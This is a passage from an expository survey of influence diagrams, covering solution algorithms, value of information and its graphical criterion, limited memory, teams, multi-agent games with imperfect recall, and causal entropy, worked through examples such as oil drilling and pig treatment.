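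The intermediate steps add further computation. To eliminate a variable, a program multiplies together all the tables that contain it, and the new table covers every other variable in those tables. A bad elimination order creates huge tables, and finding the best order is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A program can eliminate the variables of a Bayesian network in any order, but in an influence diagram it must follow the alternation of sums and maxima, which rules out many good orders.

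**Junction trees.** Jensen and colleagues organize the elimination by grouping the variables into overlapping clusters and linking the clusters in a tree. The program starts at the leaves, eliminates the variables that occur only there, and passes smaller tables inward until it reaches the root. The amount of computation depends mostly on the size of the largest cluster. Their four-decision example has 16 variables but no cluster of more than five. If each variable had two values, the largest table would have 32 entries, compared with 65,536 for a table over all the variables. The tree also shows which information is irrelevant to a decision. In the example, the decision maker learns the values of two variables just before her second decision, but only one of them matters for that choice.

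Later authors found ways to shrink the clusters further. In an example from *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2013), a tree built in the style of Jensen and colleagues has a cluster of six variables, while a tree that does not have to follow the reverse order of time needs no cluster larger than four. Even so, *Solving Multistage Influence Diagrams using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2012) calls the junction tree method infeasible for all but very small diagrams, mainly because the fixed order requires so much memory. Its alternative, branch-and-bound search, explores the possible courses of events and abandons any branch whose most optimistic estimate falls short of the value of a plan already found.

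**Beliefs instead of histories.** Hansen and colleagues borrowed their method from research on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). Two histories may leave the decision maker with the same probabilities for everything she cannot see. If future rewards depend only on what she cannot see, the same plan is best after both histories, so the method doesn't need to plan for them separately.

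The oil example shows how the method uses this. Let p be the probability of oil. A plan has one expected payoff if there is oil and another if there is none, so its overall value is linear in p. Drilling at once is worth 150p − 50, and doing nothing is worth 0. Testing and then following the result is worth 85 if there is oil and −15 if there is none, or 100p − 15 overall. The three other plans that begin with a test are to drill whatever the result, to drill only after a negative result, and never to drill. None of these three is best for any value of p, so the program can discard them. The remaining plans give a complete solution, whatever probability of oil the landowner starts with. Doing nothing is best if p is below 0.15, testing and following the result is best if p is between 0.15 and 0.7, and drilling at once is best if p is higher. At p = 0.4, testing and following the result gives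 the familiar 25.

With more hidden states, the lines become planes in more dimensions, and the program needs linear programming (a technique for optimizing under linear constraints) to find which plans to discard. The saving can be large. Hansen and colleagues solved the maze in less than a minute, and the best strategy fitted into a graph with only 123 action nodes.

The method fails when few plans can be discarded. Hansen and colleagues also tried it on a problem in which a farmer observes his wheat and its mildew, then chooses one of four fungicide treatments. There are only 64 histories, but there are 4¹⁶ ways of matching treatments to observations, about four billion, and many of them are best for some set of beliefs. The program could not finish within 30 minutes. When it averaged over the hidden variables first, as Shachter's algorithm does, it took a fraction of a second. The program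 can use either order, but it has only rules of thumb for choosing between them. *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams* (Hansen, 2021) developed the combination further, so that one calculation can use histories for some variables and beliefs for others. Hansen wrote that the best existing algorithms for influence diagrams could handle no more than a few decisions.

**Integer programming.** Commercial optimization software can also be used to find the best plan. In *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) give each option in each state of knowledge a variable that is 1 if the plan chooses it and 0 if not. For every combination of decisions and observations, the program computes in advance its contribution to the expected utility, averaged over the hidden variables, which the decision maker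 never sees. In the oil example, "test, positive, drill" contributes 27.6 and "test, negative, do not drill" contributes −2.6. The solver then looks for the consistent set of choices with the highest total, which is 25 in this example.

Terho and colleagues tried this on a larger oil problem, in which the prospector can order several tests but must choose them all before seeing any result. With six tests, their program took about 10 seconds on average, against 804 and 1,878 seconds for two earlier formulations of the same general kind. With seven, it took 107 seconds, and the other two found nothing within an hour. With eight, it ran out of memory. The new formulation therefore handles one more test than the earlier two, but the computation required still grows exponentially. They did not compare it with Hansen's method, and they say one of the older formulations works remarkably well on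 problems built like a POMDP. Their own is meant for problems without that repeating structure, such as deciding whether to inspect and repair a turbine.

An integer program can also handle aims that backward recursion cannot. Suppose the landowner's bank forbids any plan with more than a 10% chance of a dry well. Whether she may drill after a positive result then depends on what she would have done after a negative one, because both count towards the same 10%. She can no longer settle each situation separately, as backward recursion requires, but she can add the bank's rule to the integer program as another constraint.

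### What an observation is worth

The value of information is the gain in the best attainable expected utility when an observation is made available before a decision. To compute it for a variable X and a decision D, an analyst solves the diagram twice, with and without an information arc from X to D, and subtracts:

$$\text{VOI}(X)=\max_{\pi}EU(\pi)\Big|_{\text{with } X\to D}-\;\max_{\pi}EU(\pi)\Big|_{\text{without } X\to D}.$$

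The idea of putting a value on an observation goes back to a 1966 paper by Howard. In the oil example, the test result raises the owner's best expected payoff from 10 to 30, so it is worth 20, which is the most she should pay for the test. At a price of 5, her expected gain from buying the test is 15.

The 20 comes from the negative result, since she would drill without the test and would still drill after a positive result. A negative result keeps her from drilling a dry field with probability 0.48, which saves 0.48 × 50 = 24, but it also makes her pass up a field with oil with probability 0.04, which costs 0.04 × 100 = 4.

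Knowing for certain whether there is oil would be worth more. She would drill only where there was oil and earn 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average, so this knowledge is worth 30. Nobody can sell her such knowledge, but the figure is still useful because no survey of the oil can be worth more than 30 to her.

An observation is worth something only if it might change what the decision maker does, however much it reduces her uncertainty. If the owner had begun with a probability of oil of 0.9, a negative result would lower it to 0.53, and drilling would still be worth about 29. She would drill whatever the result, so the test's value of information would be zero. Yet her uncertainty about the oil, measured by entropy, would fall on average from 0.33 to 0.21 nats.

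The worth of an observation also depends on what else the decision maker knows. The truth about the oil is worth 30 to an owner who has no test result but only 10 to one who has, because with the test she can already expect to make 30. One observation can also make another more valuable. Suppose someone wins a prize for guessing whether two fair coins match. Seeing one coin is worth nothing, because the chance of a match is still one half, but seeing both makes the guess certain. An analyst who values observations one at a time would find each coin worthless and stop there. Analysts use this "myopic" analysis despite its known weakness because the number of combinations of observations grows so fast. *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* keeps the computation small by using one slightly enlarged junction tree to compare what happens if the decision maker observes a variable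 early, late or never, instead of building a new tree for each case.

### Why free information cannot hurt

For a single person who maximizes expected utility and can observe at no cost, the value of information is never negative. Adding an information arc leaves every probability and utility in the diagram unchanged. It also adds policies without removing any, since she can ignore what she observes. The best policy with the arc is therefore at least as good as the best policy without it. Algebraically, this is the inequality that a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum.

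The claim is about averages. In 4 cases out of 100, the test leads the owner not to drill a field full of oil that she would otherwise have drilled. She would have been better off without the test in those cases, but she could not have known that in advance.

The argument depends on all its conditions. She loses by making an observation that costs more than it is worth. The argument also fails if observing changes something else in the diagram, as when a test damages the thing it measures, or if she dislikes knowing. It covers only one decision maker, because a rival who knows she has looked may act differently.

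### Telling from the graph which observations are useless

The d-separation test can sometimes show that an observation is worthless before anyone has put in a single number. For a diagram with one decision, the rule is this. Take a variable X that the decision does not influence. Observing X can be valuable only if X is not d-separated from the utilities that the decision affects, given the decision itself and everything else the decision maker observes. In symbols, X is worthless if

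$$X \perp U_D \mid \{D\}\cup pa(D)\setminus\{X\},$$

where U_D stands for the utility nodes that can be reached from D along the arrows.

The rule includes only utilities the decision affects because predicting the others doesn't help in making it. For example, the result of a lottery the landowner has already entered helps her predict her future wealth but not decide whether to drill. The rule conditions on the decision because an observation always has a path to the utility through the choice it informs, even when the observation is useless. It conditions on the other observations because X can be valuable only if it adds something to them.

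*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The utility is the person's fitness, which depends on calories and physical activity. The program cannot observe physical activity, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker, and the diagram has an arrow from physical activity to the step count. The step count passes the test because the path from it back to physical activity and forward to fitness is a fork with an unobserved middle node.

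A second observation could be an estimate of walking distance that the tracker calculates from the step count alone. This observation fails the test because every path from it to fitness, except the one through the recommendation, goes through the step count, which the program already observes. The estimate is therefore useless whatever the probabilities and utilities are, although it might be worth having if the program did not observe the step count.

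One observation can also make another useful. Suppose the landowner could find out whether the laboratory's instrument was faulty on the day of her test. The state of the instrument has nothing to do with the oil, so learning it would be worthless to someone who had not seen the result. But Result is a collider between Oil and the instrument's state, so seeing the result opens the path between them. A positive result is weaker evidence of oil if the instrument was faulty, so learning the instrument's state may be useful to her once she has seen the result.

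### What it means that the criterion is complete

An observation that fails the test is worthless whatever the numbers in the diagram, as several authors had proved by 2001. One that passes may still be worthless for particular numbers. In the coin game, seeing one coin passes because an arrow runs from each coin to the prize, but it is worth nothing if both coins are fair. If the second coin instead landed heads nine times in ten, seeing the first would raise the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 0.9.

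Completeness means that whenever an observation passes the test, some choice of probabilities and utilities for the same graph makes that observation valuable. No other rule based only on the graph could therefore correctly rule out more observations. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as the first correct proof for diagrams with one decision. Two other groups found the result independently, and one of them also has a criterion for several decisions.

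Completeness does not follow from the corresponding theorem about d-separation, which says only that variables that are not d-separated are dependent under some assignment of probabilities. An observation can be dependent in this way and still be useless, as the test result is for the owner who starts out 90% sure of oil. Proving completeness requires a case in which the observation changes the best choice, and Everitt and colleagues construct one. Nielsen and Jensen tried to prove completeness in 1999 but, according to Everitt and colleagues, showed only that the utility depends on the observation. Nielsen and Jensen's criterion, read literally, also conditioned on the observation it was testing, which blocks every path from it, so even useful observations would fail.

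The criterion also saves work in solving a diagram, because the program can first delete any information arc that fails it and so make the policy table smaller. Terho and colleagues recommend this as a routine first step, but warn that it is safe only for someone who maximizes expected utility and nothing else. The landowner with the strict bank shows why. Testing and drilling after a positive result gives her a 12% chance of a dry well, which breaks the 10% rule. If her plan must name one option for each state of knowledge, her best plan within the rule is never to drill, which earns nothing. If she can also see the throw of a die, she can test and then drill after a positive result unless the die shows a six. This lowers the chance of a dry well to exactly 10% and earns her 20 on average. The die is therefore worth 20 to her, even though it has no connection with the oil and fails the graphical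 test.

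## What changes when the decision maker forgets, or when knowledge is divided among several?

Backward recursion relies on perfect recall, but people forget and organizations often keep poor records. To have perfect recall, the pig breeder would need to write down every test result and injection for each animal and look them up before each decision. If he keeps no records, he knows only the current month's test result and the pig's age. A company faces a similar problem when one manager must act without knowing what another has seen or decided.

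### When only the drawn arcs count

In the diagrams discussed so far, the decision maker could remember a variable even if the diagram showed no arc from it to the current decision. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, dropped this convention. In a limited memory influence diagram, the decision maker knows only the variables that have an information arc into the decision. An analyst who wants perfect recall must draw every arc. The diagram also needs no path through all the decisions, so it can represent people who act at the same time.

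The pig problem shows how much forgetting can reduce the number of possible plans. A healthy pig sells for 1,000 Danish kroner and a sick one for 300, and an injection costs 100. The test is positive for 80% of sick pigs and 10% of healthy ones. Without records, the breeder has two possible states of knowledge each month, so he has 2⁶ = 64 plans to choose from, compared with more than four trillion with full records.

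With full records, the breeder's best plan earns an average of 729 kroner per pig. He never injects in the first month. He injects in the second month if both tests so far were positive, and in the third if the latest test was positive or both earlier ones were. Without records, his best plan earns 727 kroner, so keeping records is worth only 2 kroner per pig. Under this plan he again never injects in the first month, and afterwards he injects whenever the current test is positive.

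### Improving one decision at a time

Without records, the breeder cannot simply start from the last decision and work backwards. In the third month he does not know whether he has already treated the pig, so the probability that it is ill depends on what he usually does in the first two months. But the best policy for those months depends on what he will do in the third.

Lauritzen and Nilsson's method for such problems, single policy updating, starts from any plan, which sets a policy for every decision. It picks one decision and holds the policies at the others fixed. For each state of knowledge at that decision, it finds the option with the highest expected utility, and these choices become the new policy there. It then does the same for the next decision, and stops when a full round brings no improvement. Expected utility never falls and there are finitely many plans, so the method always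 ends.

In the pig example, Lauritzen and Nilsson started with a breeder who tosses a coin each month to decide whether to inject, which earns 644 kroner. Updating the rule for the third month raised this to 667, then updating the second month's rule raised it to 690 and the first month's to 727. A second round of updates changed nothing. There are only 64 plans, so they could also check them all, and the plan they had found was the best.

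In general, though, the method guarantees only a solution that no change to a single decision would improve. Suppose two decisions, each between A and B, are made without knowledge of each other. The payoff is 2 if both are A, 1 if both are B, and 0 otherwise. If both are B, changing only one lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, so the method stops there, even though choosing A for both would double the payoff.

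Lauritzen and Nilsson recommend a random start, which works in this example. When the second decision is a coin toss, choosing A at the first is worth 1 on average and choosing B is worth 0.5, so the method picks A at the first decision and then A at the second. But a random start can also fail. If choosing A and then B instead had a payoff of −3, A at the first decision would be worth −0.5 against a coin toss and B would be worth 0.5. The method would then pick B at both decisions and stay there, with a payoff of 1. If it updated the second decision first, it would find the payoff of 2.

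According to Terho and colleagues, the diagram-solving program Hugin uses Lauritzen and Nilsson's method by default, so it may miss the best plan in some limited-memory diagrams. Another program, GeNIe, tries every plan but assumes perfect recall.

### Solubility: when one pass is enough

In some diagrams a single pass through the decisions is certain to find the best plan. These diagrams are soluble, which means that the decisions have an order in which the best policy at each one does not depend on the policies at earlier ones. The d-separation test can check this, as van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, explain. Give each decision Dᵢ an extra parent Πᵢ, which stands for the policy at that decision. The diagram is soluble if, for some order and for every i,

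$$\{\Pi_j : j<i\}\perp U(D_i)\mid \{D_i\}\cup pa(D_i),$$

where U(Dᵢ) stands for the utility nodes that Dᵢ can affect. In other words, someone who knows what the decision maker saw and chose at Dᵢ would learn nothing more about these utilities from her earlier policies.

The oil diagram is soluble with Test first and Drill second. The new node for the testing policy has an arrow only to Test, and the owner knows her choice at Test when she decides whether to drill. Every path from the testing policy to the drilling payoff is therefore blocked at Test. She can work out what to do after a positive result without knowing how she decides whether to test.

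Now suppose she can use either a careful laboratory or a sloppy one, and she forgets which she used. The diagram then has no arc from Test to Drill. This opens the path from the testing policy through Test, Result and Oil to the drilling payoff, because Result is an observed collider. How strongly a positive result indicates oil now depends on which laboratory she tends to choose. But her best choice of laboratory depends on what she will do with the result, so the diagram is no longer soluble.

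In a soluble diagram, the last decision has a policy that is best whatever the earlier policies are. After finding it, the analyst can treat that decision as a chance node, with the policy as its probability table. The decision before it is now the last one, so she can repeat the step until she reaches the first. Single policy updating therefore finds the best plan in one round if it starts with policies that choose at random and updates them from the last decision to the first.

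The coin tosses are essential. Suppose that in the example with A and B, the first choice is known when the second is made, which makes the diagram soluble. The method can still get stuck if it starts by choosing B at the first decision and B at the second, whatever the first was. The first choice is never A, so a bad response to A does not affect the expected payoff, and the method need not correct it. Changing the first choice to A then appears to yield 0. With a coin toss at the first decision, the method has to find the right response to A as well. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that two of Zhang's results from 1994 are inaccurate because of this problem.

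Every diagram with perfect recall is soluble, but a diagram can be soluble with much less memory. The ski shop diagram, for example, stays soluble without the 30 arcs for earlier stocks and orders, because the owner needs to know only the current stock.

The diagram for the breeder without records is not soluble, but we can judge his plan against a soluble variant. Lauritzen and Nilsson imagined that each month he also knows the pig's true health, test result and treatment from the month before. The best plan then earns 732 kroner. Since extra information cannot make the best plan worse, no plan in the original problem can earn more than that. The plan that earns 727 kroner is therefore within 5 kroner of the best. This kind of bound is useful when there are too many plans to check.

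### Which observations can she safely ignore?

The graphical test from the single-decision case also applies when there are several decisions. Lauritzen and Nilsson proved that if an observation fails the test at one decision, some best policy for that decision ignores it, whatever the policies at the other decisions, so the analyst can delete the arc from the observation to the decision without loss. For example, in the variant where the breeder knows what the pig's health was a month ago, last month's test result adds no useful information, so he can forget it.

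Deleting one arc can make another useless. Suppose the landowner reads a review of two astrologers, consults one for free, hears a prediction and then decides whether to drill. At first, the arc from the review to her choice of astrologer passes the test, because the review is relevant to the prediction, and the prediction may influence whether she drills. But the prediction has nothing to do with the oil, so the arc from it to the drilling decision fails, as do the arcs for remembering the review and the choice of astrologer. Once these arcs are deleted, her choice of astrologer affects nothing she cares about, so the arc from the review to that choice fails too.

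The analyst should therefore repeat the test until every remaining arc passes. Lauritzen and Nilsson showed that the order of deletion doesn't affect the final diagram. Deleting useless arcs sometimes makes an insoluble diagram soluble, and never does the reverse.

Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that this procedure is complete for chance variables in soluble diagrams, so any such observation can be valuable if its arc remains after all the deletions.

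The proof is harder than with one decision because a later choice can make up for something the decision maker missed earlier. Suppose a player sees how a coin lands and then makes two moves, remembering the result for both. If she is paid for matching the coin with her second move, knowing the result doesn't help her choose her first.

To make the coin useful at the first move, van Merwijk and colleagues add another task, which works like a game with two envelopes, each containing a random digit, 0 or 1. The player opens one envelope, then names an envelope and a digit. She earns 1 if that envelope contains that digit, and another 1 if the envelope matches the coin (heads for the left, tails for the right). If she sees the coin first, she opens the matching envelope and earns 2. If she sees it only after opening an envelope, half the time she has opened the wrong one and must guess the digit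 in the other, so she earns 1.75 on average. Seeing the coin before the first decision therefore raises her average earnings by 0.25. The full proof links such tasks together for any number of decisions.

The criterion does not cover remembering one's own past decisions. In the example with A and B, an arc from the first decision to the second satisfies the criterion but has no value, whatever the payoffs. The decision maker can plan the best pair of choices in advance, so she does not need to see the first choice when she makes the second.

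### What is known about insoluble diagrams

In an insoluble diagram, a past decision can be worth remembering because it can carry information about something the later decision maker cannot see. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) give an example in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. The first decision maker sees a coin toss and makes a choice. The second sees only that choice and must call the coin, and the payoff is 1 for a correct call. If the first copies the coin and the second copies the first, they always earn 1. If the second cannot see the first's choice, their expected payoff is at most 0.5.

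A criterion that Lee and Bareinboim published in 2020 can show that some observations in insoluble diagrams, including remembered decisions, have no value. Nobody had shown whether the criterion is complete, but Carey and colleagues proved a partial result. Roughly, if every decision in a diagram affects the utility, every observation passes the ordinary test, and the first of Lee and Bareinboim's separation conditions fails for every observation, then each observation is valuable for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

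Carey and colleagues could not prove the same for the other conditions. To show that an observation can be valuable, they need a case in which the decision maker cannot get the same information another way. In some graphs, earlier decisions can reveal it. For example, two earlier choices could be the same when the coin lands heads and different when it lands tails. Someone who sees both choices can then work out how the coin landed, even though neither choice reveals this alone. Carey and colleagues think a complete criterion will need new ideas to deal with this problem.

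Even a complete criterion would show only whether an observation can be valuable, not how valuable it is. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) studies how valuable information is in game trees, and measures that value as a ratio instead of a difference. In one example, a buyer cannot tell a good used car from a lemon, and a perfect inspection has a value of 2.

### Teams

Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, define a team as people who agree on the probabilities and utilities but make different decisions. Team members may know different things. The paper treats the team as one person with imperfect recall. If the first member to decide learns something that the second does not, it is as if one person had learned it and then forgotten it. The diagram does not need to show who makes each decision.

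One example, adapted from Marschak and Radner, is a shipyard with a new dock and an old, less efficient one. A dock supervisor first decides whether to move some equipment to the old dock. Then a western and an eastern manager, who both know the supervisor's choice, each decide whether to accept an offer for one ship. Each manager knows the price in their own market but not in the other's.

If the equipment stays in the new dock, a western sale alone earns 11 at a high price and 9 at a low one, and an eastern sale alone earns 19 at a high price and 1 at a low one. Selling both ships means using the old dock, which costs an extra 15. Moving the equipment lowers the profit on a single sale by 2 but raises the profit on selling both ships by 5. The two prices are correlated in the original example, but here each is high half the time, independently of the other, to keep the arithmetic simple.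 The table shows the profit if the team follows its best plan.

| Western price, eastern price | Stay, managers share prices | Stay, they do not share | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 19 | 15 | 20 |
| Low, high | 19 | 13 | 18 |
| High, low | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Low, low | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 14.5 | 12 | 13.5 |

If the managers share their prices, the equipment should stay where it is, because they can arrange to sell only the more profitable ship. If they do not share, the supervisor should move it. After the move, the western manager can accept every offer and the eastern manager only high ones, which is the best they could do even if they knew both prices. Sharing the prices is worth 14.5 − 13.5 = 1 on average.

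If the managers don't share information, each one's best policy depends on the other's, so the diagram is insoluble. Changing one policy at a time can get stuck, as it did at B and B. Detwarasiti and Shachter therefore also look for plans that can't be improved by changing a set of decisions together. In the example, changing both choices at once moves the managers from B and B to A and A.

### Several agents with different aims

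When the decision makers want different things, an analyst can use a multi-agent influence diagram, which Koller and Milch introduced in the early 2000s. Each decision node and utility node belongs to one agent, and each agent maximizes the sum of their own utilities. The analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium rather than one best plan. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only their own policy.

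The graph also shows which other decisions an agent must consider when making one. A decision D relies strategically on a decision D′ if the policy at D′ can affect which policy is best at D. Koller and Milch's test for this, called s-reachability, works like the test for solubility. It adds a parent to D′ to represent the policy there. D relies on D′ if this new node is not d-separated from the utilities of D's owner that D can affect, given D and D's parents.

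*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving taxi that decides whether to offer a passenger, Alice, a discount. The taxi pays a penalty if it has made too few journeys and Alice refuses the ride. Alice sees the price but not the number of journeys. The taxi's decision relies on Alice's, because the taxi needs to know which prices she would accept. Alice's decision does not rely on the taxi's, because she sees the price and does not care why the taxi offered it. The analyst can therefore solve Alice's decision first and then the taxi's.

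In another of their examples, Alice applies for a job with Bob. She is hardworking or lazy, with equal probability, and can send either of two signals at no cost. Bob sees the signal but does not know whether she is hardworking. Alice's best signal depends on how Bob responds to each. Bob's best response depends on which signals she sends when hardworking and when lazy, because that determines what he can infer from a signal. Each decision relies on the other, so neither can be solved first.

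An analyst can draw these relations as a second graph, with an arrow wherever one decision relies on another. If the graph has no cycles, the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. If the graph has cycles, but none among a single agent's decisions, the game still has an equilibrium, though the agents may have to randomize at each decision.

### Randomizing once, or at every decision

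Fox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful agent does not remember what they saw or chose earlier. An absent-minded agent does not even remember whether they have already made the decision. For game trees, *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) likewise describes absent-mindedness as a player's inability to tell whether she has been in the same situation before.

Both kinds affect how an agent can randomize. A behavioural policy, the only kind used in the earlier sections, randomizes separately at each decision. A mixed policy randomizes once, at the start, to choose a complete plan, which the agent then follows. With perfect recall, every mixed policy has a behavioural policy that gives the same results, because at each decision the agent can take their earlier choices into account.

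For a forgetful agent, behavioural and mixed policies can differ. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies, a game in which each chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day. If his two choices disagree, he loses, but by then he has forgotten the first one. If he tosses a coin at each decision, he contradicts himself half the time. If he always plays heads, Alice can exploit this. With a mixed policy, he tosses a coin once and plans either heads both times or tails both times, so he is consistent and Alice still cannot predict him. Every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in mixed policies, but Fox and colleagues show that this one has none in behavioural policies.

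Absent-mindedness can make the behavioural policy better. In a well-known example by Piccione and Rubinstein, a driver passes two exits that look alike and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Taking the first exit pays 0, taking the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. He has only two fixed plans, always exit or always drive on, so no mixture of plans can earn more than 1. If instead he leaves with probability p each time he reaches an exit, he earns on average

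$$4p(1-p)+(1-p)^2.$$

His expected payoff is largest at p = 1/3, where it is 4/3. Randomizing separately at each exit gives him a chance of driving past the first exit and taking the second, which neither fixed plan allows. An agent who is not absent-minded has no such reason to randomize, because against any fixed behaviour by the others, some deterministic plan is at least as good as any behavioural policy.

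Allowing mixed policies guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but a mixed policy can require a huge number of probabilities. A behavioural policy for the pig breeder with full records needs 42 probabilities, one for each state of knowledge, whereas a mixed policy may need one for each of his more than four trillion plans.

Agents can also coordinate through a mediator, who randomly draws a plan for everyone and privately recommends each agent's part to them. If nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation, this is a correlated equilibrium. The outcome can depend on when the recommendations arrive. In the job example, Bob gets 10 for hiring a hardworking Alice, 0 for hiring a lazy one and 6 for hiring nobody. Alice gets 4 from the job if she is hardworking, 6 if she is lazy, and 0 without it. If the mediator gives Alice her whole plan at the start, a lazy Alice knows which signal a hardworking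 one would send and can copy it. In every such equilibrium Bob never hires her, so she gets 0 and he gets 6.

Fox and colleagues consider a mediator who recommends each decision only when an agent reaches it. The mediator picks a secret signal at random, reveals it to Alice only if she is hardworking, and advises Bob to hire her if she sends it. A lazy Alice guesses the signal half the time, so when Bob sees it, Alice is twice as likely to be hardworking as lazy. Hiring her is then worth 6.67 to him, compared with 6 for hiring nobody. On average Alice now gets 3.5 and Bob 6.5. Both are better off because the mediator revealed less at the start.

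### How hard are these problems?

Even finding the best plan for one agent, with everyone else's policies fixed, can be very hard. Fox and colleagues studied whether any plan earns that agent more than a given amount. In general, this question is complete for the class NP^PP, which combines two difficulties. There may be a huge number of plans to search, and computing the expected utility of even one plan may take too long.

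If the graph is close enough to a tree (technically, if its treewidth is bounded), a computer can evaluate a single plan quickly, but the question is still NP-complete because there are so many plans. If instead the agent has few decisions and few observations at each, there are few plans to search, but evaluating one can still be hard. Fox and colleagues conclude that the problem is manageable in general only if evaluation is easy and the agent has few decisions.

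When agents forget too much for the guarantee to apply, finding out whether a game has an equilibrium in behavioural policies is harder still. Fox and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the diagram. The equilibrium with the patient mediator is easier to find, and a computer can do it in polynomial time if the graph is close enough to a tree and no agent's own decisions rely on each other in a cycle.

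## How can the uncertainty of choices be measured when information arrives step by step?

The methods described so far work out what a decision maker should do, but people often depart from the best plan, so predicting what she will do is a different problem. Entropy can measure how unpredictable a choice is, but its value depends on what the observer knows, as it did for the landowner's two neighbours, only one of whom saw the test results. When there are several decisions, the observer's knowledge changes between them, so the measure has to be defined in terms of what he has seen when he predicts each one.

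### Two ways to condition on a sequence

Let A₁, …, A_T be the choices in order, and let S_t be whatever the decision maker learns between the choices A_{t−1} and A_t. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, call the S variables side information. They use the causally conditioned probability of the actions, which is

$$P(A_{1:T}\,\|\,S_{1:T})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}).$$

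Each factor is the probability of one action given everything observed and chosen before it. If the decision maker has perfect recall, these factors are simply her policy. The double bar distinguishes the product from the ordinary conditional probability,

$$P(A_{1:T}\mid S_{1:T})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(A_t\mid S_{1:T},A_{1:t-1}).$$

The formulas differ only in one subscript, t or T. Ordinary conditioning predicts each action from the whole record of observations, including those made after the action.

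In the oil example, S₁ is empty because the owner knows nothing when she decides whether to test, and S₂ is Result. Suppose she orders the test with probability 0.591. She then drills with probability 0.958 after a positive result, 0.128 after a negative one and 0.622 without a test. (These odd figures come from maximizing causal entropy, a method explained later.)

If the result is positive, the causally conditioned probability that the owner tests and drills is 0.591 × 0.958 = 0.566. The ordinary conditional probability is 0.958, because a positive result proves that she tested. She could not have used the result to decide whether to test, but ordinary conditioning uses it to infer that decision.

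For any fixed result, the causally conditioned probabilities of all the possible actions add up to 1. With a positive result, the probability is 0.566 for testing and drilling, 0.025 for testing and not drilling, and 0.409 for not testing. Not testing is included, even though a positive result never occurs without a test, because these probabilities come from applying the owner's policy step by step, and she decides whether to test before seeing any result. They are therefore different from the frequencies of the actions among cases with a positive result.

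### Separating the agent from the environment

The joint probability of all the actions and observations splits into two causally conditioned parts:

$$P(A_{1:T},S_{1:T})=P(A_{1:T}\,\|\,S_{1:T})\;P(S_{1:T}\,\|\,A_{1:T-1}).$$

This follows from applying the chain rule of probability in time order, S₁, A₁, S₂, A₂ and so on. The factors for the actions form one product, which is the policy, and the factors for the observations form the other. The observation factors, P(S_t | S_{1:t−1}, A_{1:t−1}), describe how the environment responds to what the agent has done. Hidden variables such as Oil do not appear because the observation factors already average over them.

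For the sequence of testing, getting a positive result and then drilling, the agent's part is 0.566 and the environment's part is 0.48, the probability that a test comes out positive. Their product is 0.272.

The ordinary split, P(A | S) P(S), gives the same product, 0.958 × 0.284. But the 0.284, the overall probability of seeing a positive result, depends on the owner's habits as well as on the geology and the test. It would rise to 0.48 if she always tested. Someone who knows the test's accuracy but nothing about the owner can write down the environment's part of the causal split, but not P(S). This is why the causal split suits Ziebart and colleagues, who take the environment's part as given and estimate the policy.

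### Causal entropy

Causal entropy is the average surprise under the causally conditioned probability:

$$H(A_{1:T}\,\|\,S_{1:T})=E\big[-\ln P(A_{1:T}\,\|\,S_{1:T})\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}).$$

Causal entropy is the average total surprise of a neighbour who knows the owner's policy, sees each result when the owner does, and predicts each of her choices just before she makes it.

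It is never smaller than the ordinary conditional entropy. By the chain rule for entropy,

$$H(A_{1:T}\mid S_{1:T})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(A_t\mid S_{1:T},A_{1:t-1})\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}).$$

The inequality holds term by term. Each term on the left conditions on everything the matching term on the right does, plus the later observations, and extra observations never increase entropy on average.

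In the oil example, nothing precedes the decision to test, so its entropy is unconditional and equals 0.68 nats. The entropy of the drilling decision is 0.17 after a positive result, 0.38 after a negative one and 0.66 without a test. These situations have probabilities 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41, so the weighted average is 0.44. The causal entropy is the sum of the two decisions' entropies, about 1.11 nats.

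The table compares three neighbours. All of them know the policy, and when they predict whether the owner will drill, they already know whether she tested.

| What the neighbour sees of the result | Entropy of Test | Entropy of Drill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| The result, when the owner sees it | 0.68 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| The result, before predicting anything | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

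(Some totals differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding.) The middle row is the causal entropy and the bottom row is the ordinary conditional entropy. The difference between them comes entirely from the decision to test. A result of "positive" or "negative" shows that the owner tested, and "None" shows that she did not, so the neighbour in the bottom row already knows whether she tested and doesn't have to predict it.

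The ordinary measure can mislead badly when the policy is more extreme. An owner who tosses a coin for each decision has a causal entropy of 1.39 nats, the highest possible for two yes-or-no choices. Her ordinary conditional entropy is only 0.69 nats, as if half of her behaviour followed a rule.

The two entropies are equal if later observations reveal nothing more about earlier choices. That would happen if the government published a survey of every field regardless of what the owner did. It also happens if she always tests, because a neighbour who knows her policy then learns nothing about that choice from the result.

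### From Marko to Kramer
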